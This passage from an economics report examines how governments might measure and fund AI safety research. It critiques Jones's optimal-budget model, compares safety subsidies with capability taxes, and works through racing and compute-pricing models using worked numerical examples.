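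The baseline also has to include a forecast of spending without the subsidy, because spending is already expected to grow. If philanthropic giving triples in 2026 and a government starts its subsidy that year, a simple before-and-after comparison will count money that donors had already decided to give as an effect of the subsidy. With growth this fast, the forecast will be rather uncertain.

An often repeated estimate puts spending on AI safety research at about $100m in 2024. Such estimates add up grants from the main philanthropic funders that aim to reduce extreme risks from advanced AI. They leave out government institutes, university payrolls, undisclosed grants and, probably the largest omission, research that developers pay for themselves. On the rough calculation above, Anthropic's safety compute alone may have cost more than $100m in the first six months of 2026.

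The gap between the $100m and the bulletin's $550m overstates how much funding grew in a year, because the bulletin also covers policy work and other activities that a narrower count would exclude. Some of the increase is real, since Longview says it directed more than twice as much in 2025 as in 2024.

Counting people gives a rough check. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. Assuming each technical researcher costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the technical total is $150m a year, excluding compute. The headcount is also uncertain. Its author guessed what fraction of staff at many non-technical organizations worked on AI safety, and agreed to add more developers to the non-technical list after a reader objected that it included Google DeepMind but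 not its main competitors.

### Governments and universities

Government institutes have visible budgets, but these cover more than research. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported funding of £66m a year, or a little under $90m. This also pays for testing companies' models and advising ministers, while other budgets pay for the public supercomputers the institute uses. Canada launched its institute in 2024 with C$50m over five years, an average of C$10m a year.

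Research councils' spending on AI safety is harder to measure. A grant for "trustworthy AI" might support work on keeping control of advanced systems or work on bias in hiring software, and somebody has to read the proposal to find out which. Two careful people could reach quite different totals from the same list of grants.

There seems to be no worldwide figure for what universities spend on AI safety research. Governments and philanthropists fund much of the safety research at universities, so adding universities' research budgets to those funders' grants would count the same dollars twice. Universities' own funds mainly cover staff time, buildings and computing. If a professor earns $200,000 and spends a quarter of her time on safety, her university contributes $50,000 a year, even if she has never applied for a safety grant. A reasonable baseline would count such contributions as university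 spending and count grants as spending by the funders.

### Comparing safety with capabilities

Comparisons between safety and capability spending often mix definitions. For example, dividing OpenAI's $34bn of costs in 2025 by the $100m estimate gives a ratio of 340 to 1. This ratio means very little because the $34bn includes the cost of serving customers and the $100m excludes OpenAI's own spending on safety.

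Anthropic's compute figures allow a fairer comparison because they cover both kinds of research at the same company in the same week. If 6% of research compute went to safety, the other 94% went to capability research and mixed work, a ratio of about 16 to 1. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the ratio is about 7 to 1. Counting mixed work differently could change these ratios a lot. If another 10% of research compute served both purposes equally, counting it as safety would raise the safety share from 6% to 16% and lower the ratio to about 5 to 1.

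This ratio comes from one week at one company that presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so it would be unwise to apply it to the whole industry. The comparison also leaves out salaries, which could shift the ratio in either direction.

### What to ask recipients to report

A funder doesn't need a complete account of the world's safety spending, but it does need comparable records from the organizations it pays. At a minimum, each recipient should report:

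- its spending on safety research for the two years before the grant and every year during it, with salaries, compute and other costs on separate lines;
- the compute in chip-hours, by type of chip, as well as in dollars, since prices change quickly;
- its capability research, if it does any, under the same headings;
- mixed work on a line of its own, and routine testing, security and product safety on others;
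- who paid for each part, and how much it passed on to other organizations.

This might take a small university group an afternoon. A large developer would have to label its computing jobs as it runs them throughout the year, because a company that knows which week will be counted can schedule its safety experiments for that week. Outsiders could use the same records to check promises such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superhuman AI.

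An independent reviewer should also check a sample of the labels, particularly for mixed work, where a recipient has most to gain from a generous classification. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor figures like these. A government could require such access for its larger grants. It should ask for the first report before paying out any money, because afterwards the recipient has a reason to understate its earlier spending.

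## Setting the size of the budget

A record of current spending gives a government a starting point but doesn't show how much it should spend. Economists often approach such questions by asking how much people would pay for a lower chance of dying. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this method to AI and finds that the United States could justify spending several percent of its GDP every year. The method is useful, but his own figures don't support the headline percentages.

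### What a small reduction in risk is worth

American regulators routinely put a price on small changes in the risk of death, based mainly on how much more people earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job with a one-in-10,000 annual risk of death, the group receives $10m for one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, not what anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

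At $10m per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the annual US GDP per head of about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He claims only that people will accept large economic losses to avoid dying, not that this was the right amount.

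The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. The right amount to spend also depends on how much of the risk that spending would remove, so Jones needs a model.

### Jones's model

A typical person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and spending *x* on making AI less dangerous. At the end of a period, ten years in the main case, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*). If it doesn't happen then, it never will. The person chooses *x* to maximize

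*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) · *β* · *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the satisfaction from the rest of the person's life, and *β* discounts the future. Another dollar of safety spending means a little less consumption today and a slightly better chance of living to enjoy *V*. The person should keep spending until the two balance:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) · *β* · *V*

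The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the same condition becomes

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* · *δ* · *v*

The first factor, *η*, is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself. The third, *v*, is the value of remaining life divided by annual consumption.

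For a rough answer, Jones takes 0.01 for effectiveness, so that 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He takes 1% for the risk. Dividing $10m by average US consumption of $56,000 gives about 180 for the value of life. The product is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

which suggests spending a little under 1.8% of GDP.

Effectiveness changes as spending rises, so the full model uses a curve of the same shape as the one in the two-developer example. In the main case, the risk is 1% without spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75%. The best budget is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if the initial risk is 1% but spending can remove at most a fifth of it. These figures count only people alive today. Adding one future generation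 as large as the present one raises the best budget in the main case to 29.5%.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The average budget was 8.1% of GDP. The budget was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. Only about 2% of runs gave a positive budget below 1% of GDP, the range that includes every existing research program. The 65% figure depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that large spending is right.

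### When the right budget is zero

The model calls for no spending when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones shows that this happens when, approximately,

*ξ* · *T* · *W* < 1

where *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the length of the period in years, and *W* is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, *ξ* is 0.5 and *T* is 10. To find *W*, Jones takes a 40-year-old with forty years to live. The catastrophe would come in ten years, so it would cost that person only the last thirty, which after discounting are worth about 120 years of consumption. Multiplying by the removable risk of 0.5% gives *W* = 0.6.

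The product is 3, well above 1. But if spending were only a fifth as effective, or money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

### A check on the percentages

The budget of 15.8% of income fails a simple cost-benefit test. For someone with an income of $85,000, it costs about $134,000 over ten years. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10m per life. Even eliminating the risk would be worth only $100,000.

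The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption and assumes people pay for safety throughout a ten-year period, but it counts only one year of their payments. Jones avoids this in his opening calculation by spreading the $100,000 over two decades, but he does not make the same adjustment in his equations.

Correcting this means dividing the value of life by ten. The rough calculation then gives 0.18% of GDP a year instead of 1.8%. In the condition for zero spending, *T* drops out, and the product falls from 3 to 0.3, or to about 0.4 without Jones's approximation. The best budget in his main case is therefore zero.

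Dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect on the equations as dividing the risk by ten, so the corrected budgets are easy to find. The table keeps Jones's other assumptions. He reports the first three figures in the middle column, and the last two come from solving the same equations.

| Catastrophe probability without spending | Best annual budget, Jones's equations | Best annual budget, counting all ten years of payments |
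|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the correction, spending becomes worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4%, and many more of the simulations would give zero spending. This does not seriously weaken the case for safety research, because nobody knows how effective the spending is.

### The effectiveness of spending

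Because no measurement of effectiveness exists, Jones assumes a figure and tries a wide range of alternatives. His main case is rather pessimistic about small budgets. In it, removing half of the removable risk would cost about $31tn, which is roughly US GDP. In the two-developer example, $14bn is enough, but that figure is invented too.

A field that spends a few billion dollars a year probably still has projects that would achieve far more per dollar than the average project in a program costing trillions. But returns on Jones's curve diminish so slowly that the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the hundredth billion. A government therefore learns little from a corrected budget of zero about whether to fund the next billion dollars of research.

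The model also covers anything that makes AI less dangerous, not only research. In slides from August 2025, Jones lists slowing development and concentrating on narrow uses such as medicine as possible strategies. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the work at a conference, replies in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. The first claim seems too strong, since developers already use safety methods that came from research. But if Gans is even partly right, spending money on research alone would reduce risk less than spending the same amount on everything that might help.

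### A case for a smaller program

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of programs instead of a curve. They propose that the US government spend less than $400bn over a decade on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect this spending to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

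Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of humanity. Among 330 million Americans, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7m each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27tn. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. With a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit shrinks to $646bn, still well above the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8m, a discount rate of 3% and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, benefits exceed costs by more than 20 to 1.

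The weak point is the estimated reduction in risk, which is the authors' judgment. They defend it by imagining a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours and asking whether the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They give no separate estimate for AI. Research on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10bn of the total, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics, so the whole package could pass the test even if the AI part achieved nothing.

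Their approach can still be applied to AI alone by calculating how much risk a budget would have to remove to be worth its cost. At $10m per life, a one-percentage-point cut in the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans is worth $34tn. The table uses that figure without discounting.

| Budget | Cost over ten years | Fall in catastrophe probability needed |
|---|---|---|
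| Shulman and Thornley's AI program | $10bn | 0.0003 points |
| $100bn a year | $1tn | 0.03 points |
| 1% of GDP a year | $3.1tn | 0.09 points |
| 15.8% of GDP a year | $49tn | 1.4 points |

The $10bn program is easy to justify. Even on Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, it needs to lower the risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. Jones's slides describe $100bn a year as straightforward to justify. To be worth its cost, that budget would have to remove about a thirtieth of a 1% risk, which is plausible but far from certain. The last budget would have to remove more than the entire 1% risk.

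Jones said in an interview that he couldn't give an exact figure for the right budget, but that it was far above current spending (Gilson 2026). The table supports his claim that spending should be higher, but not his claim about how much higher.

### How far to trust the estimates of risk

Jones's 1% figure is well below the median survey estimates of 5% to 10%. In the corrected version of his model, raising it from 1% to 5% raises spending from nothing to 8.3% of GDP. But the survey questions weren't limited to the next decade, so the answers can't simply replace Jones's figure. Shulman and Thornley, who rely partly on such estimates, note that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording changed slightly.

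The case for the smaller budgets depends less on this dispute. If research removes a fixed fraction of the risk, then a risk five times lower makes the research worth a fifth as much. A program with estimated benefits of twenty times its cost would still return four times its cost, but one that only just broke even would no longer be worth funding.

Another doubt concerns the value Jones places on a life. The economist Judith Chevalier, who discussed his work at the same conference, compared AI with asteroids. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) estimates that the US has spent at most $3bn on protection from asteroids and that this may have halved the danger. Over ten years, that would save about 4,100 American lives on average, at roughly $0.75m each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5m. With a tenth of that value, the optimal budget in the main case would be zero, even under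 his uncorrected equations.

Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may struggle to judge very small probabilities. She also cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense. The low spending may therefore reflect how governments set budgets more than what citizens want. It still suggests that a program costing 1% of GDP would face political difficulties that a value-of-life calculation leaves out.

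### Willingness to pay is not a budget

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find an even greater willingness to pay. In one of their cases, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone immediately and, if it doesn't, a 1% chance of doing so fifty years later. People would give up at least 10% of their consumption every year, forever, to escape both risks. This figure is the maximum they would pay for complete safety, which no research program can offer.

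Even if money could buy safety, a government couldn't spend such sums quickly. One percent of US GDP would come to more than $500m a year for each of the roughly 600 people who worked on technical AI safety in 2025. Some of the money could go to compute, but compute is scarce too. Gan's model, in which developers give up compute for safety, may be closer to the real constraint than Jones's, in which society gives up consumption. How fast the field can grow depends partly on how the government pays for the work.

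Governments also have to pay to reduce dangers other than AI. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert all of them, even if each would be worth averting on its own. This matters little for an AI safety budget of a few billion dollars. But if AI safety took 8% of GDP, pandemic prevention would have to compete for what remained, and people would feel each further sacrifice more.

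### When most of the beneficiaries live abroad

Jones's model has a single payer who receives all the benefits, so nobody can free-ride. He doesn't say which government should pay, though he ends by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, could fund the research. Chevalier points out that Jones's comparison with Covid fails here. A lower risk of extinction benefits every country, including those that don't pay for it. During Covid, people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first.

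A government doesn't need to reduce its budget in proportion to its share of the world's population. The calculations for the United States already count only American lives, and a program that is worth its cost on that basis is still worth it if foreigners also benefit.

A smaller country needs a larger reduction in risk to justify the same spending. For the United States, a further $1bn is worth spending if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 3.4 million. Chevalier notes that estimates of the value of a statistical life in Europe are about half those in the US. For a country of 34 million people that uses $5m per life, the same $1bn would have to lower the probability by at least one in 170,000, twenty times the reduction required for the US.

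The two-developer example shows how far one country might go alone. The best total spending for the world is $96.6bn, which would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 5.04%. A government whose citizens would bear a fifth of the loss would want total spending of $64.4bn, which would reduce the probability to 5.2%. If its citizens would bear only 4% of the loss, it would stop at $32.2bn, and the probability would be 6%. Only the proportions matter here, because the example assumes a loss of $50tn, far below what a value-of-life calculation would give.

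In this example, a large country gets most of the available safety by acting purely in its own interest, because the most productive research is funded first. But the smaller country then has no selfish reason to contribute, since total spending is already above the $32.2bn it wanted. This is unfair to the larger country's taxpayers, though they are still better off than if their government had waited.

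Cooperation matters more for expensive projects. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1tn and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is worth only $646bn to the United States, so the US should not pay for it alone, but a group of countries could profitably share the cost. A government should therefore immediately fund the projects that are worth the cost for its own citizens, and negotiate with other countries over the rest.

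## Subsidizing safety or taxing capabilities

A government can lower the probability of catastrophe by paying for safety research or by making it more expensive to develop powerful AI. The two policies correct different market failures. A subsidy pays a developer for findings that its rivals can use for free. A capability tax charges developers for the risk they impose on others, and it also slows the race between them if it makes speed less profitable.

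Economists usually recommend a separate policy for each market failure, because a policy aimed at one tends to leave the other in place. A capability tax gives developers no reason to do safety research that benefits their rivals, and developers that receive a safety subsidy still gain from reaching new capabilities first.

In principle, a tax based on how dangerous each developer's systems are would remove most of the need for a subsidy, because developers would do safety research to reduce their tax. But nobody can measure a small probability of catastrophe accurately enough to tax it. A practical tax falls on something countable, such as compute, and a developer owes the same amount whether or not its systems are safe. Even a perfect tax on danger would leave safety research somewhat underfunded, because one developer's findings would also lower its rivals' taxes.

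### The precedent of clean energy

Climate policy faces the same two market failures, pollution and research spillovers. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hemous, 2012) models an economy that produces goods from clean and dirty inputs. Scientists work on whichever input they expect to be more profitable. Dirty technology starts out ahead, so it attracts most of the research and gets further ahead, until the environment collapses.

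A high enough carbon tax could redirect the scientists by itself, but it would cut consumption more than necessary. The best policy combines a carbon tax, mainly to reduce current emissions, with a subsidy that moves research toward clean technology. If the two inputs are close substitutes, the government can eventually stop intervening, because clean technology becomes the more profitable field.

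The comparison with AI fails here because a method for inspecting neural networks can't replace a neural network the way a wind farm can replace a coal plant. Safety research complements capability research, since people can do more with a powerful system they trust. A safety subsidy therefore won't reduce the dangerous activity the way cheap wind power reduces coal burning, and may increase it. The subsidy also has no natural end date, since temporary subsidies in the climate model cannot prevent disaster when clean inputs are poor substitutes for dirty ones.

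### Both policies in the two-developer example

Suppose a tax halves the pace of capability research, and that this lowers the starting risk *d* from 10% to 5%. Suppose also that a subsidy pays 99% of the cost of safety research. This share leads developers to choose the total amount of research that is best for the world, because each developer bears only 1% of the damage from a catastrophe. The table shows the results when safety research can remove half of the risk (*f* = 0.5) and nine tenths of it (*f* = 0.9).

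| Policy | Safety spending, *f* = 0.5 | Catastrophe probability, *f* = 0.5 | Safety spending, *f* = 0.9 | Catastrophe probability, *f* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $4.5bn | 9.0% | $16.2bn | 5.0% |
| Tax only | $0 | 5.0% | $2.4bn | 4.5% |
| Subsidy only | $96.6bn | 5.04% | $108.3bn | 1.04% |
| Both | $82.7bn | 2.54% | $94.5bn | 0.54% |

When *f* is 0.5, the tax and the subsidy reduce risk by almost the same amount, even though developers stop funding safety research under the tax. With half as much danger to remove, the first billion dollars of research is worth only $625m to the developer that pays for it. Using both policies halves the risk again and requires less research than the subsidy alone.

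When *f* is 0.9, the tax reduces risk very little. A developer stops paying for research once another billion dollars would protect only a billion dollars of its own money. This happens at 4 percentage points of removable risk, whatever the starting risk was. If a tax makes AI less dangerous, developers reach that point sooner and do less research, so the tax lowers only the part of the risk that research can't remove, from 1% to 0.5%. The subsidy keeps research going until only 0.04 points of removable risk remain.

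The choice also depends on the cost of delay, because the tax makes people wait longer for any benefits from AI. The tax revenue itself isn't lost to the world, since the government can spend it. When *f* is 0.5, research costs and the expected loss from a catastrophe total $2.62tn with the subsidy alone and $1.35tn with both policies, before counting the cost of delay. Adding the tax is therefore worthwhile if the delay costs less than about $1.26tn. When *f* is 0.9, the limit is $264bn. If AI would add $1tn a year to world output and the tax postponed it by a year, the tax would be worth adding when *f* is 0.5 but not when it is 0.9.

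A government that could use only one policy would choose the tax when *f* is 0.5 and the delay costs less than about $117bn. When *f* is 0.9, it would choose the subsidy even if the delay cost nothing.

The assumption that halving the pace halves the danger also matters a great deal. If slowing down reduced the starting risk only from 10% to 8%, developers would still stop funding safety, and the tax alone would leave a risk of 8% when *f* is 0.5, only slightly below the 9% without any policy.

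### How racing undoes part of a subsidy

The table leaves out the race, which could make a subsidy less effective than it looks. Gan tests this in his model of three developers, who must all devote more compute to safety but can choose how much to spend on capability research.

| Compute for safety | Compute for capability research when racing | Catastrophe probability when racing | Catastrophe probability under a common rule on speed |
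|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety compute lowers the probability by 21 percentage points, while a common rule on speed lowers it by 69 points without any extra safety compute.

Developers speed up because safety knowledge reduces the hazard at every later stage, so a month of delay removes less of it and is no longer worth accepting. When 25% of compute goes to safety, they put the other 75% into racing, and stop there only because no compute is left. In reality, a developer that left no compute for customers would soon run out of money. Gan's model leaves out income from customers, so it may well overstate how much developers speed up.

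The experiment also rests on rather pessimistic assumptions about how much funding can speed up safety research. Gan assumes that half of all safety learning happens without dedicated compute and that the other half has steeply diminishing returns to compute. Under his formula, five times the compute makes safety knowledge grow only about 62% faster.

A subsidy might instead lead to better methods, so that the same compute produces more safety knowledge. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed. But they respond by raising capability research to 61% of compute, so the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

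As a rough estimate, a 30% loss in the two-developer example with *f* at 0.5 would mean that the subsidy alone lowers the risk from 9.0% to about 6.2%, instead of to 5.04%. The subsidy would still be well worth paying for, but the case for also limiting speed would be stronger.

### Taxing the winner

A tax can slow the race by making victory less valuable. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, study this with an all-pay contest, in which every team bears the cost of competing but only the winner receives the prize. The prize is the first AI with abilities as general as a person's. If a team invests *x* and its rival invests *y*, the team's chance of success is

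*m* · *x* / (*b* + *x* + *y*)

where *m* is the best chance its technology allows and *b* is the difficulty of the problem. Each unit of investment costs *c*, and the prize is worth 1. Teams want the best possible chance of winning, provided they don't expect to lose money. With a tax rate of *t* on the prize, a team is willing to keep investing until the total reaches

(1 − *t*) · *m* / *c* − *b*

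The team with the highest limit invests up to that limit, and weaker teams stay out. Suppose the strongest team has *m* = 0.8, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.2. Without a tax, it invests 3 units and has a 60% chance of success. A 50% tax reduces its investment to 1 unit and its chance of success to 40%, and at a tax rate of 75% or more, it doesn't enter.

Only one team is active in this example, partly because teams are assumed to care more about winning than about profit. If the strongest team maximized profit, it would invest 1 unit instead of 3 without a tax, which could let weaker rivals compete.

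Naudé and Dimitri want the tax rate to depend on how "friendly" the winning system is. A system the government scored at 0.9 out of 1 would face a 10% tax, and one scored at 0.2 would face an 80% tax. Their model shows that a tax would discourage the race, but it can't show whether a tax would make the winner more careful, because teams in the model choose only how much to invest and not how safe to make their systems. A government might also struggle to collect an 80% tax from the owner of the world's most powerful AI if that system were unfriendly.

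The paper recommends combining the tax with public procurement, in which the government pays for a friendly system and writes safety constraints into the contract. It also considers a second prize for systems that fall short of general intelligence. The second prize would encourage more research but also make it more likely that somebody builds the dangerous system.

In Gan's model, taxing all of the developers' profits at the same rate would change nothing, because it would shrink the gain from speed and the loss from a catastrophe in the same proportion. Taxing only the winner's extra profit would work much better. Gan doesn't model such a tax, but one of his sensitivity checks has the same effect as taking two thirds of that extra profit. In that check, developers cut capability research from 50% of compute to 8.4%, and the catastrophe probability falls from 75% to 48.7%, a larger reduction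 than he gets from five times as much safety compute. In practice, tax officials would have trouble working out how much of a company's profit came from being first rather than from being good at what it does.

### When nobody knows how large the danger is

A tax can do harm if the danger turns out to be small. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) study a race in which developers decide each round whether to take precautions. Skipping precautions makes a developer *s* times as fast but may cause a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well.

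The results depend on the chance of disaster and on *s*, the speed of a careless developer relative to a careful one. When the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/*s*, developers are better off as a group if they all skip precautions. Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), they take precautions without outside pressure. In between, everyone would gain if all were careful, but careless developers do better individually, so the others copy them. Policy has something to correct only in this middle range, which runs from 33% to 78% if carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast.

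Han and colleagues compare sanctions, in which careful developers slow down careless ones, with rewards, in which they speed up other careful developers. Both also slow the developer that uses them. At intermediate levels of danger, sanctions generally reduce carelessness more, even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. But sanctions that slow the target a lot and the punisher only a little also suppress risk-taking when the danger is low, which the paper calls over-regulation. Rewards do not have this side effect. The paper concludes that rewards are the safer choice while the danger is unknown, and that sanctions may work better once people know it is high.

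These are sanctions between competitors, not taxes, though a capability tax set too high could have the same fault. The rewards work by making careful developers faster, so they aren't quite research subsidies either.

The 33% cutoff is also far too high for catastrophic risks, because a disaster in this model hurts only the developer that caused it. If a disaster also did outsiders a hundred times as much harm as the prize is worth, the same reasoning would put the cutoff at about 0.3%, and over-regulation would be a problem only if the danger were very small.

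*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a way to avoid much of the side effect. Sanctioning only developers that have broken a voluntary safety commitment still reduces carelessness in the middle range, without suppressing useful risk-taking elsewhere. A government could adapt this by asking for such commitments in return for research grants and penalizing recipients that break them.

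### When developers and regulators disagree

Even a government with a good estimate of the danger may be unable to set the right tax if developers don't share its view. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) compares taxes on the harm a product has caused with taxes on the harm the government expects.

A tax on actual harm works if everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose instead that a product would earn $5bn, and the government expects it to do $10bn of damage to outsiders while its developer expects only $2bn. The developer expects to pay a $2bn tax, so it releases the product, although the government expects it to do more harm than good. Charging $10bn in advance would stop the release.

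Guerreiro and colleagues show that even an advance charge needs two corrections. First, a developer that underestimates the harm also underestimates its own share of it. The correction for this is small if outsiders bear nearly all the damage, as they do in the two-developer example. Testing creates a more serious problem. A developer can release a product to a few users first to learn from the results, but an optimistic developer expects good news, so it overvalues the trial and exposes too many people. To correct for this, the government would have to know how optimistic the developer was, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

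The paper's solution is a system of permits. The regulator either allows a release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether the product may stay on the market. The regulator doesn't have to know what the developer believes. Financial regulators have run similar trials since 2015, and Anthropic chose a limited release for its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

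This approach works better against fraud or misinformation than against loss of control. In the model, damage grows with the number of users, so a small trial does little damage. A system capable of escaping human control might do so during training, before it had any users. Permits also don't fund the research that would make a system safe enough to approve.

Disagreement weakens a generous subsidy much less. In the two-developer example with *f* at 0.5, if the developers believed the starting risk was 1% when it was 10%, and the government paid 99% of the cost, they would still fund $50.5bn of safety research. The true risk would fall to 5.4% instead of 5.04%. With grants or contracts, the government could set the amount of research directly, and the developers' beliefs would matter even less.

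Joshua Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) is more favorable to taxes and liability. It models a government that wants to influence how much effort goes into each of two competing lines of research, one of which may cause harm. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, taxes set in advance can produce the best outcome in Gans's model, but developers' private beliefs prevent this in theirs. Gans also finds that liability after the fact often works better than restrictions imposed beforehand, though liability helps only with harms a company could afford to pay for.

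His model also implies that, under some conditions, it is better to concentrate research money on the potentially harmful technology than to spread it across several. The best policy depends on how large the harm might be compared with the benefits, which people disagree about in the case of AI.

### The dangers of going slowly

Opponents of a capability tax can argue that slowing down is dangerous too. If only one country imposes the tax, developers elsewhere may overtake the ones that pay it. That limits how much delay any government will accept. In Gan's racing model, a common rule with no deadline reduces the probability of catastrophe to 6%. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most twelve months, the probability is 47%.

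Delay also prolongs exposure to existing dangers. Suppose a generation of AI systems carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year until better systems replace it. Spending four years at that stage instead of two would raise the total risk from about 2% to almost 4%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), cited in Gan's paper on compute allocation, show that faster technological development can reduce cumulative risk when staying at the current level of technology isn't safe.

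In Gan's racing model, delay adds safety knowledge but also prolongs exposure to danger. When developers devote half their compute to capability research, the cumulative hazard is about 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. An extra month of delay lowers the hazard by about 0.108 through added safety knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure. If the full-speed takeoff lasts nine months instead of eighteen, the reduction is 0.110 and the increase is 0.064. The increase is larger because the same danger is concentrated in less time. Delay lowers the hazard overall in both cases, but by much less in the second.

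When Gan assumes no safety learning, delay adds to the danger at every speed. This casts doubt on the tax's best result in the two-developer example, the 5.0% risk when *f* is 0.5. That figure assumes that slowing down halves the danger even though developers have stopped paying for safety research. Some learning might continue as people gain experience with existing systems. But a government that taxes capabilities to gain time should make sure that someone is still paid to do safety research during that time.

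## Changing the price of compute

The same chips can run safety experiments or train a more powerful model. Developers will do more of both if a government makes compute cheaper, and less of both if it makes compute more expensive. Either policy could make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on which kind of work changes more.

A tax on compute can easily raise the risk of catastrophe in the two-developer example. One developer in the invented accounts used earlier spends $1.5bn of its $2.25bn safety research budget on compute, so a 20% tax on compute makes its safety research about 13% more expensive. If this holds for both developers, they do only $2.0bn of safety research (at pre-tax prices) instead of $4.5bn, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 9.0% to 9.5%. The tax helps only if it also slows capability research enough to lower the starting risk from 10% to below 9%.

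### When expensive compute is safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out when a higher price reduces the danger. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ). This produces a level of performance *p* and a level of safety *s*:

*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^*α* / *p*^*θ*

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is. Using 1% more compute for performance raises performance by about *β* percent, and using 1% more compute for safety raises safety by about *α* percent. The important term is *θ*, which measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. When performance rises by 1%, safety falls by about *θ* percent unless the developer spends more on safety.

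A developer's safety, *s*, is its odds of not causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a nine in ten chance of not causing one. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster hurts every developer.

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price of compute lowers the risk if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so *α*/*β* is 1. If cheap compute lets a developer use four times as much for each purpose, its performance doubles. Its safety would also double if performance stayed the same, but because performance doubles, the result is divided by 2^*θ*. The middle column of the table shows the result for a developer that starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

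| *θ* | One developer's risk after using four times the compute (from 10%) | Total risk after the price of compute doubles (from 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 8.9% |

The last column comes from solving the model's equations for two developers that can change both how much compute they buy and how they divide it. The calculation assumes that either developer could cause a disaster and that each would lose as much from a disaster as the prize is worth. Even doubling the price changes the risk by only about one percentage point, and it raises the risk if *θ* is below 1.

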